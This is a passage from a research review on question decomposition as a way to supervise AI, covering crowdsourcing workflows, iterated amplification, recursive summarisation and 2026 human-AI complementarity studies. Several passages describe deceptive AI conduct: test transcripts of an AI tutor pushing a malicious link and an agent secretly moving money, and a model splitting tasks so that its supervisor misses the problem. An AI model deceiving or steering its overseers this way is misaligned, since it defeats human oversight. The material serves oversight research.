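It moves a job through three kinds of task. In a partition task, a worker divides the job, for instance by writing an outline for an article about New York City. In map tasks, several workers each find one fact for a section of the outline. In reduce tasks, other workers turn the facts for each section into a paragraph. The software then joins the paragraphs.

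The team produced five articles in this way, at an average cost of $3.26 and with about 36 small tasks each. It paid eight other people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the group articles at 4.01 out of 5 on average and the individual ones at 3.75. This result is encouraging but weak, because there were only 13 articles and the group articles were much longer, at 658 words against 393. Workers who were used to tasks that pay a few cents may also have been unwilling to spend long on an article, even if they could have written a better one. The raters scored the use of facts, the grammar, the structure and how much they liked the article, not whether the facts were true.

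A single worker wrote each outline, and in one of the five articles a bad outline spoiled the work that followed. To address this, the researchers tried merging outlines, which suits open-ended work better than voting does. They collected 20 outlines for another article and gave 20 workers three outlines each to merge. Other workers preferred the merged outline to an original one 61% of the time.

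The team's hardest test, turning a scientific paper into a news story, took 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100. The paper was about how social influence affects which songs become popular. Many workers found its main point, but no opening paragraph or description of the research mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would succeed. Splitting the work may not have caused this omission, since one of the paper's authors said that many professional reporters had missed the finding too.

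CrowdForge lets workers decide how to split a job into parts, but the job's designer decides which stages it goes through. A worker who receives a part that is too big can't split it again unless the designer has planned for that.

### Letting the crowd plan the work

Turkomatic (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) removes this restriction and comes closest to a question tree. A requester describes a job in ordinary language. If a worker thinks it is simple enough to do for the payment offered, she does it. Otherwise, she splits it into smaller tasks, which the system offers to other workers, who face the same choice. Workers also check one another's contributions. Once the parts of a task are done, someone merges them into an answer to the larger task, and the merging continues up the tree until the original job has an answer.

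A worker who splits a task here writes a plan for others to carry out, whereas H can wait for one answer before asking the next question. Suppose she divides "Plan a weekend in Chicago for my family" into "Find a hotel", "Choose restaurants" and "List things to do". Someone who sees only the first task doesn't know about the children or the budget. He may find a hotel that suits a business traveller, and the worker who merges the answers may not notice the mistake, since each answer fits its own task.

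The requester can prevent this by watching the tree of tasks as it grows. She can reword a task, change how someone has split it, edit an answer or ask the crowd for a new one. In two evaluations, Kulkarni and colleagues found that crowds were only partly successful when they planned without supervision, and that the requester's interventions substantially improved the quality of the work.

This is useful evidence about software, but it weakens the case for trusting a tree of isolated workers. The requester knows what she wants and can see every branch, so part of the improvement comes from her view of the whole task, which the workers lack. She also has to recognise when a task has been split badly. She can do this for a family weekend, but may be no better at it than the workers for a transit system.

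The students in the 1975 study also had trouble with planning. In a small extra trial, Armstrong and colleagues let 11 students break up two problems themselves and gave another 11 a ready-made breakdown. The students who made their own did worse on both problems, although with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Work that outgrows its plan

Plans still need to change when the workers are skilled. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks, with software managing the handovers. These teams needed about half the working time of self-managed teams, but on fairly narrow jobs. Bernstein (2017), who had worked on the project, said in a presentation that such teams could revise an interface but not design a product, and could build a quick prototype but not engineer software.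 His group had been unable to find a process "structured enough for computation to help, without over-constraining it".

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue more generally that fixed workflows adapt poorly to complex work, which changes as people do it. For example, a designer may discover halfway through that users need a different product, but the next person in the workflow is still waiting for drawings of the old one.

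The objection applies most directly to systems like CrowdForge, in which somebody sets the stages beforehand. A question tree can adapt more easily, because H may choose her next subquestion after seeing the last answer. But in the basic design, a worker five levels down who realises that the root question rests on a mistake can't change it. She can only answer the question she was given, and the workers above her may not see what her answer implies. Persistent workspaces and reflection would help.

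### What carries over to supervising AI

The estimation studies give a rule for any question tree, which is to split a question only if the parts are easier than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. The crowd systems provide a second rule, which is that someone should check the split before others work from it. People who build systems from language models already borrow from this work. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to show which tactics suit which goals. For example, a designer who wants varied answers can send the same request to several workers or several model calls.

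These accuracy figures don't apply to supervision, because MacGregor and Armstrong could look up every answer in an almanac or fact book, whereas a supervisor needs help when she has nowhere to look. The participants were also cooperative, or at worst careless. Their errors were unintentional and sometimes cancelled out, but an expert who wants to deceive a judge can make every error in the same direction. In the dropout example, he could push the final estimate to more than double the true figure by raising each of the four parts by only 20%, and a judge who sees one part at a time might accept all four.

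## Experiments that replaced people with machine-learning models

Ought's participants filled in their trees by hand, which was slow and expensive. Supervising AI systems would require far larger trees, so models would have to do most of the work. Researchers first tried this in 2018 with small networks that learned to follow simple rules. By 2025, language models were splitting tasks themselves and passing the parts to other models.

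### Five puzzles, with a program in place of the person

The 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues reports the first test of iterated amplification, the loop in which a model learns from the person it is helping. No people took part, so a hard-coded program played the part of the person (H) and split the questions. The researchers chose five puzzles for which a computer could work out every answer, so they could measure how well the model (X) was learning.

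| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* moves? | Make half the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables first | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
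| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

A permutation σ sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after 13 moves, written σ<sup>13</sup>(1). The program has two rules, one for even numbers of moves and one for odd:

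σ<sup>2*k*</sup>(*x*) = σ<sup>*k*</sup>(σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*))

σ<sup>2*k*+1</sup>(*x*) = σ(σ<sup>*k*</sup>(σ<sup>*k*</sup>(*x*)))

H can look up a single move and always gets the right answer. For anything longer it has to ask X.

| Question | What H finds out | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| σ<sup>3</sup>(1) | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 2, σ(2) = 7 | 7 |
| σ<sup>6</sup>(1) | σ<sup>3</sup>(1) = 7, σ<sup>3</sup>(7) = 4 | 4 |
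| σ<sup>13</sup>(1) | σ<sup>6</sup>(1) = 4, σ<sup>6</sup>(4) = 2, σ(2) = 7 | 7 |

While X is untrained, H gets only the first of these right, because it needs only lookups. Once X has learned three-move questions, H can answer six-move questions, and so on up to 63 moves. Unrolling the whole tree for 63 moves would take 63 lookups, but once X can do 31 moves, H needs only two calls to X and one lookup.

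Errors limit how quickly the puzzles can get harder. If X is right 95% of the time for 31 moves and its errors are independent, H will be right only about 90% of the time for 63 moves, and X, which imitates H, will do slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues therefore started with sets of eight items and made the puzzles harder only when X could predict at least 85% of the replies.

The program itself did little of the splitting. A second model, H′, learned to imitate its decisions, and H′ and X together produced the data on which X trained, so the program had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 calls per task. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. It learned a little faster and used about half as much computation per question, but it needed tens of millions of examples, more than paid staff could answer. Paid staff could split 24,000 questions,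 though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions than their puzzles did.

One of the program's rules finds the first point on the shortest route from *x* to *y*. H asks X that same question, gets a second candidate either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of *x*, and keeps whichever is closer to *y*. A tree of people following this rule would never finish, because each person would pass the same question down to the next. The rule works in the training loop because X always gives some answer, however poor, and each comparison can replace it with a better one.

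The experiment showed that the loop can be stable when the splitting is correct. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it provides no evidence that people can split interesting questions, because the program already had a correct method for every task.

### Teaching GPT-2 to split questions

In 2019, Ought tried ordinary language instead of puzzles. It fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the Complex Web Questions dataset. A typical question asks where the river that starts at Shannon Pot ends. The system had to split this up by asking which river starts there, looking up the answer on Google, and then asking where that river ends. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought didn't report a score for the same model without splitting the questions, so it's unclear how much splitting helped.

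Ought also collected its own estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species. A person would split this into the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the first by the second. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. That figure may understate its ability, since a question can have several good breakdowns and only one counted as a match. But GPT-2 learned to split these questions only when Ought put the data into a rigid format, with the two quantities and the formula on separate lines.

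The team also measured how much training data such a model would need. It confirmed an earlier finding that halving a model's error (its loss on new examples) requires multiplying the training data by a constant that depends on the task. If the constant were ten, cutting the error to an eighth would take 1,000 times as much data. Ought used these estimates to choose its format, and called the results weak initial evidence that fine-tuning on decompositions might be promising.

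### Summaries of books that the checkers hadn't read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used people again, this time to judge a model's work on a task too long to judge as a whole. They trained GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time.

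Each book was split into passages by a fixed rule. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Each summary was five to ten times shorter than the text it came from, and the longest books needed four levels of summaries.

Paid workers gave feedback at every level. At first they wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two summaries by the model, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. At the lowest level they read a short passage of the book. At higher levels they read the model's summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that feedback from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

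Their results also support Ought's decision to have people judge answers instead of writing them. Choosing between two summaries took a third as long as writing one. In a test on short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and about 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average they were much better than the model's.

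Many of the model's summaries read like a list of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, from a version trained only on human examples, mentions his time at college and a voter campaign, then someone called Laura who has cancer, without explaining who she is, and then US policy in the Middle East. Each detail may have belonged in the summary of its own passage, but nobody summarising that passage could know whether it would matter to the book as a whole.

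Recursive summarisation can also miss a theme that builds up gradually. A novel may develop resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in the first summary. The resentment then never appears in the final summary, although any reader of the book would notice it.

The model summarized a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character asks for the heroine's hand, and wrote that he had proposed marriage. The rest of the chapter, which the model didn't see, makes clear that he wants to dance. A worker at the next level couldn't have caught the mistake, because she saw only this summary. She was told to judge the new summary against it, so one that repeated the proposal would count as good. Ratings for whole books were significantly lower than for any single level, as one would expect if such mistakes build up.

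More feedback near the top of the tree might have made the summaries more coherent, but Wu and colleagues had difficulty training there. A model trained only on the first group of passages and one summary of that group did about as well as models trained on the full tree. Their last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Newer models have made the tree less necessary for reading. GPT-5 can take in 272,000 tokens, which is enough for most novels, but the person judging its summary still hasn't read the book.

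### Finding the step that failed

By the time Ought returned to factored cognition with language models, it was mainly interested in whether a person could find out why an answer was wrong. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described in *Iterated Decomposition* how they improved the programs behind Elicit, Ought's research assistant. A developer could use ICE, Ought's Interactive Composition Explorer, to open any step of a trace and read exactly what the model had received and returned.

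The developer starts with a simple breakdown of the task and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, she follows the trace to the step that caused the error. She then splits that step further or changes its instructions, and runs the examples again.

| Task | Test cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
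| Say how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the placebo task, Elicit's existing program ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and gave the top one to a language model. The first question was whether the trial used a placebo at all, and the program answered correctly for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 mistakes were on trials that did use a placebo, and they came from the program's choice of paragraph rather than the model's reading. According to the traces, the model had received a paragraph with no sign of the placebo in ten of these trials and one with only a partial mention in the other four.

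Reppert and colleagues replaced this step with two branches. One listed the groups of participants in the trial, asked whether any group had received a placebo, and checked whether participants could have told which group they were in. The other asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy in determining whether there was a placebo rose to 98%.

The traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from the second branch. The first branch, which followed the researchers' own way of reasoning about trials, almost never reached a firm conclusion because it kept finding that participants might have guessed their group. Without the traces, the researchers could easily have credited the first branch with the improvement. A crude program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also got 94%, although it described the placebo correctly in only 10%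 of cases.

Adding steps didn't always improve accuracy. On the question of how well participants kept to their treatment, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but accuracy fell to 54% when the team added a step to discard paragraphs that turned out not to be needed. Accuracy was highest, at 70%, when the team gave the model a few examples of good answers to show how much detail to include.

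The test on language-processing papers is the best evidence that these improvements carry over, because the researchers applied the methods from the medical task to another field. The placebo figures are much less certain because there were only 20 cases, so the rise from 25% to 65% means eight more correct descriptions.

Reppert and colleagues had the correct answers and used them to find the failures. A person supervising a system that knows more than she does would not have those answers. She could still read a trace, but would have to recognise a bad step without first knowing that the final answer was wrong.

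### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

A trace is useful for supervision only if the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, but this written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether subquestions help. They used a model from the same family as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first form of decomposition, the model writes and answers the subquestions in one continuous text. In the second, a fresh copy of the model answers each subquestion without access to the others or the original question, much like a worker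 in a question tree. The model could split questions when given 14 worked examples in its prompt, whereas GPT-2 had needed fine-tuning.

The researchers planted a mistake in one step, had the model redo the steps after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user said she thought a particular wrong answer was correct.

| Measure | No written reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
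|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

With a chain of thought, nine in ten answers stayed the same after the planted mistake, so they can't have depended much on the written steps. They depended on the steps far more when the model used subquestions. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts also reduced the effect of the user's suggestion the most, because a copy of the model that is asked only when Paramore formed doesn't see the suggestion. The suggestion still had some effect, perhaps because the copies that write the subquestions and combine the answers see the original question.

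This is direct evidence for the isolation that Ought built into its designs, but separate contexts also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought. Some of this loss came from a problem that Ought's participants would have recognised. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and repeated them when it got no useful answer.

A model whose answers depend on its steps is also more likely to give a wrong answer when a step is wrong. The planted mistakes changed a third of the answers, and a genuine mistake in a subanswer could also change the final answer. For a supervisor, the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because she can at least find the mistake by reading the steps.

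Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can see a model's actual reasoning and compare it with the text it writes. On a third test, whose examples all had "A" as the correct answer, the methods hardly differed. The results also come from one model that is now several generations old.

### Models that choose their own subquestions

In most of these experiments, people decided how to split the work. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with letting the model decide. A structure designed by people saves the model from planning and can include checks for known weaknesses, but it stays the same whatever the question. A model can fit the structure to each question, but it may leave out a necessary step or add pointless ones.

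The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues belong to the second kind. They handle long texts much as H handles pointers. Their helpers matter most when an answer depends on nearly all of the text. When the answer lies in a few documents out of 1,000, a simpler system is enough. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that had the documents in a file, scored 94.0 on such questions, slightly more than the recursive system. When the task was to compare pairs of entries, it scored only 4.8, far below the recursive system.

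The root model also has to be good at writing programs. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, many runs contained programming errors. Helpers that had their own helpers made the same errors, so the failures spread. One layer of helpers lowered accuracy on questions about code, and three layers lowered it further, to 44%. Training can reduce such problems. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on 1,000 examples of recursive work, and its scores rose by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to those examples.

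Splitting problems well is still difficult for strong models. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. In one version, they added hints on how to split them.

| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With helpers | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
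| With helpers and hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive system did much worse than the plain model in maths and computer science. The hints reversed this, which suggests that the model could solve the parts of a problem but often failed to identify them. Su and colleagues saw the same weakness in crowd workers, who often didn't notice that a question needed more than one step. The large gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret, because the recursive system could both run programs and call helpers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report a version that could only run programs.

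### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the model no choice about how to split the work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

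Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. In Ought's terms this is iteration, in which each worker passes notes to the next, here in a fixed format.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The usual voting calculation explains why such a small lead is enough. If each call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of getting all *s* moves right with a lead of *k* votes is

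(1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*</sup>.

With an error rate of one in 1,000 calls, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The actual run had no errors.

Small steps also reduced the computation needed for voting. If each call had to plan 1,000 moves, two calls would seldom agree on the whole sequence, and each would probably get it wrong. The researchers' formula implies that, with a 1% error rate per move, voting on 1,000-move plans would take over 10,000 times as much computation as voting on single moves.

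Voting works only if calls to the model don't keep producing the same mistake. In a trial that ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The team had found that errors were much more common in very long answers, about one in ten of which was wrong, and that badly formatted answers were often confused. The system discarded both kinds of answer instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

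The method requires somebody to know the strategy and define the steps in advance. The model must also be more likely to give the right answer at each step than any particular wrong one, and the answers must be short enough to compare exactly. Few of the questions that interest supervisors meet these conditions. The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. They wanted to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, which they treat as a separate ability from finding one. Their result is a practical counterpart to Ought's argument that workers could run any program one step at a time, and it also leaves open where the program comes from.

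### From getting answers to checking them

In 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought that process supervision, in which people check or approve a model's steps, was ahead of outcome training, which rewards only the final result. They reasoned that models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call, so developers had to combine many. They expected this to change, and predicted that unless someone built good tools for working with steps, outcome training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

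This forecast has largely come true for tasks where a program can check the result. Developers now train reasoning models mostly by rewarding correct final answers, and the models work out their own steps. Zhang and colleagues describe such models as the standard way of using language models. According to Reppert and colleagues, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches directly and found that feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret but needed more labelling. The two approaches have also started to merge. Zhang and colleagues trained a small recursive model by rewarding correct answers on texts of 64,000 tokens, and it learned to handle texts of a million tokens. The model split its task, as process supervision would require, but no person had approved how it did this.

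Models can also finish longer tasks than before. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, looks at the tasks a model completes half the time and measures how long they take a skilled person. For the leading models, this rose from a few minutes in 2023 to several hours in 2026. The models plan this work themselves, without being given a question tree. Most of the tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate is far below the reliability that Meyerson and colleagues achieved on their puzzle. But a model that can do several hours' work on its own doesn't need people to divide the work into 15-minute pieces.

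This changes the reason for decomposing. In 2018, splitting questions was supposed to give X abilities that neither H nor X had alone. By 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues were recommending a form of splitting that made the model's reasoning easier to trust, even though it lowered accuracy. METR can use a program to mark most of its tasks, but no program can mark a transit plan, and a person who receives a long one from a model is like the judge who can't read the review. She needs the plan split into pieces she can judge, even if the model didn't need to split the work to produce it.

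Subquestions that suit a model may not suit a person checking its work. A recursive language model may call thousands of helpers from a few lines of code, which is efficient, but nobody will read thousands of replies. It may also leave the most doubtful judgement inside a single call, where the trace shows only the conclusion. A developer can instead ask for a breakdown designed for the reader, with some loss of accuracy or more computation. Whether people then catch more mistakes depends on them as much as on the model, so testing this requires trials with human checkers.

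## Tests of decomposition as a way to supervise AI systems

Two 2026 studies led by Rishub Jain tested whether splitting hard questions into subtasks and giving some of the subtasks to people improved the final answers. Both looked for complementarity, where people and a model make different mistakes, so combining their answers can beat either alone. The participants were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies.

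### A model decides which parts need a person

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Some covered obscure facts, long stories, logic puzzles or graduate-level science. In three sets, participants read transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving its user or sabotaging a job, and had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious.

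On the 952 questions in the main test, a majority vote of unaided participants was right 49.9% of the time, and the model, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time. Participants counted as unaided even though they could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. The participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have given 77.8% accuracy.

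The researchers then took the 191 questions on which the model had been least confident. GPT-5-mini split each one into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. Participants had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8 and could comment on the rest. The model then combined everything into one answer. On average, a question had about nine subtasks, and fewer than two of them needed a person.

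This setup reversed the roles in iterated amplification, because the model chose the subquestions and wrote the final reply, while the person filled gaps. It also lacked the isolation that Ought cared about, since each participant saw the original question and the full list of subtasks.

### Separating the splitting from the sending

The method splits a question into subtasks and uses people only where the model is unsure. People can also be used this way without splitting the question. A rule can determine whose answer to use for each whole question by comparing the model's confidence with a threshold or with the person's confidence. Xu and colleagues tried several such rules, with and without subtasks, on 122 of the low-confidence questions.

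| Method | Correct, by majority vote (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaided people | 35.2 |
| Model alone | 37.7 |
| Subtasks, with people filling the gaps | 29.5 |
| Whole questions, with a rule choosing the person or the model | 36.1–41.8 |
| Subtasks, with a rule choosing that answer or the model's | 39.3–39.7 |

Splitting questions into subtasks made the results worse on its own. The gains over the model came from choosing between two answers, and people who had worked on whole questions were about as useful for this as people who had worked on subtasks. The gap between the best results, 41.8% and 39.7%, is about three questions. When the researchers analysed individual answers instead of majority votes, choosing between the person's answer and the model's was significantly better than using the model alone, but whether people had received subtasks again made no significant difference.

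The study can't fully separate the two ideas because nobody had to answer every part of a split question. Answering every part might have made the results better or worse.

Deciding what to send to people was also difficult. Across all 952 questions, the best rule for assigning whole questions raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to establish a difference of that size. People got 85 questions right that the model got wrong, but one such rule sent only nine of these to people, because the model was usually confident in its mistakes. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

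### The question that disappeared

In the smaller test, all 17 deception questions were answered incorrectly when subtasks were used. Unaided people had got nine of them right and the model 14. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all confidently without human help. No subtask in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

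These 17 questions account for the whole deficit. On the other 105, the subtask method was right 34% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided people and 30% for the model. Better instructions might prevent the failure, and Xu and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the model to ask about the assistant's conduct. But the 17 questions matter most to a supervisor, and a deceptive model could deliberately split the task in a way that looks harmless.

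Results elsewhere varied with the kind of question, although the numbers are small:

| Questions | Number | Unaided people (%) | Model (%) | Subtasks (%) | Share of subtasks sent to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by searching | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 48.6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 21.2 |

The gain on long stories is weak evidence for splitting questions into subtasks, because people answered almost none of the subtasks. The model did nearly all the work, so the method scored the same as the model. The search questions are better evidence, because they often link several facts, such as two events in the same year, that a person can look up separately.

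Answering the science questions required considering several constraints together. On some, the model gave every part a confidence of at least 0.9, sent nothing to people, and still reached the wrong answer. However, the unaided score may be too high, because the correct option was always listed first and participants chose the first option more often in this set than in others.

A third group saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, instead of subtasks. This helped mainly when the model's own answer was right. The paper suggests that participants given subtasks deferred less to the model because they didn't see its answers to those subtasks, but it also describes an interface that displayed those answers, so the difference has no clear explanation.

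### More right answers, fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues revised the method and tested it on more questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). The model now states the overall objective and explains why each subtask matters to that objective, which should keep the original question in view. It answers each subtask several times and uses agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. High-confidence answers are filled in automatically, and the person can edit them. The model may then split unresolved subtasks again, and the person reviews the final answer.

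The study used 3,957 questions, including deception cases, possibly unsafe plans for household robots, and choices between two replies to a user. 416 people made 35,613 judgements, three for each question in each condition. Gemini 3 Flash produced the subtasks.

Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with subtasks. Gemini alone scored about 63.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other of the study's two main models, 65.3%. The small overall gain hides two larger changes in opposite directions. For every 1,000 questions, the reported rates work out roughly as follows:

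| | People without help | People with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Gemini was right (634 questions) | 493 | 565 |
| Right where Gemini was wrong (366 questions) | 132 | 80 |
| Right in total | 625 | 645 |

With subtasks, people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right, but corrected about 50 fewer of its mistakes. A supervisor needs those corrections, because Gemini already provides its own right answers. Someone who always chose the better of Gemini's answer and the people's answer would have scored 76.6% when people worked unaided, but only about 71% when they used subtasks.

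The same thing happened with detailed plans for robots. People recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help and 84.9% with subtasks, but they accepted more of the safe ones when they had subtasks.

One cause may be that people had little left to do. In the set on cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks, so participants were mostly reading the model's case for its own answer. In one example, they chose between two replies to someone who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. All three unaided participants chose the reply that the original user had preferred. The subtasks were to judge which reply offered more empathetic and detailed validation. This criterion favoured the other reply, which the model had already filled in as the answer. All three participants who saw the subtasks then chose the wrong reply.

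Subtasks could also lead people away from a right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini had found the right director, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the three participants it assisted saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that the model had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of the unaided participants had found Refn.

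Shi and colleagues also tried to choose between people and models automatically, across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or models alone, whichever was better.

The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned participants at random, so some of the differences between conditions may come from who took part. An early version of the scoring software also exaggerated the benefit of subtasks on the cultural questions. It discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks, and this accounted for most of the apparent benefit until the researchers corrected it.

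### Programs split for the person who repairs them

An earlier experiment had a much better result. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people repair faulty programs that language models had written for programming contests. Their system split a program into simpler pieces, each with its own subtask, so a person could understand and fix one piece at a time.

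Wen and colleagues tested a system that chose how to split a program by how much the split helped a person repair it. They recorded how easily and quickly people repaired programs that had been split in different ways, then gave these records to a model as examples. The model used them to criticise, improve and rank new splits. In a human study of 177 hours, non-experts with this help solved 33.3% more problems, worked 3.3 times as fast, and did about as well as experts without it.

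Part of the difference may be because the two 2026 systems relied on written instructions and didn't learn from records of which splits had helped people. Programs are also unusually easy to divide. A function has defined inputs and outputs, so someone can test it separately and then run the whole program to see whether the repair worked. A participant judging whether a tutor is manipulating a user has no such test.

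Neither 2026 study included program repair, so neither replicates or contradicts this result. Models have improved greatly at programming since 2024, and the mistakes they still make may be harder for non-experts to repair. A new trial would have to use programs that current models get wrong.

### Rubrics that work like question trees

Some developers already use a form of factored evaluation in which the tree is written before the work is submitted. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce, from scratch, the research in 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. Judging a whole attempt at once would be hard, since it may contain thousands of lines of code and many experiments.

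The PaperBench team therefore wrote a hierarchical rubric for each paper with at least one of its authors. The rubric divides the task into smaller and smaller requirements until each can be graded pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves, about 416 per paper. Some concern the code, others whether the experiments ran, and others whether the results match the paper. Each requirement has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

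A small invented rubric shows how this works.

| Branch and weight | Leaf and weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Method, 3 | Builds the model as described, 2 | 1 |
| | Uses the right training procedure, 1 | 1 |
| Experiment, 1 | Runs the comparison on every dataset, 1 | 1 |
| Results, 2 | New method beats the old one, 3 | 0 |
| | Old method's error is in the expected range, 1 | 1 |

The method and experiment branches score 1. The results branch scores (3 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.25. The total is

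(3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.75.

This attempt scores 75% even though it failed to reproduce the main finding. A weighted average is useful for measuring partial progress, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to trust a result. In Ought's study of film reviews, by contrast, one bad step was enough to reject a claim.

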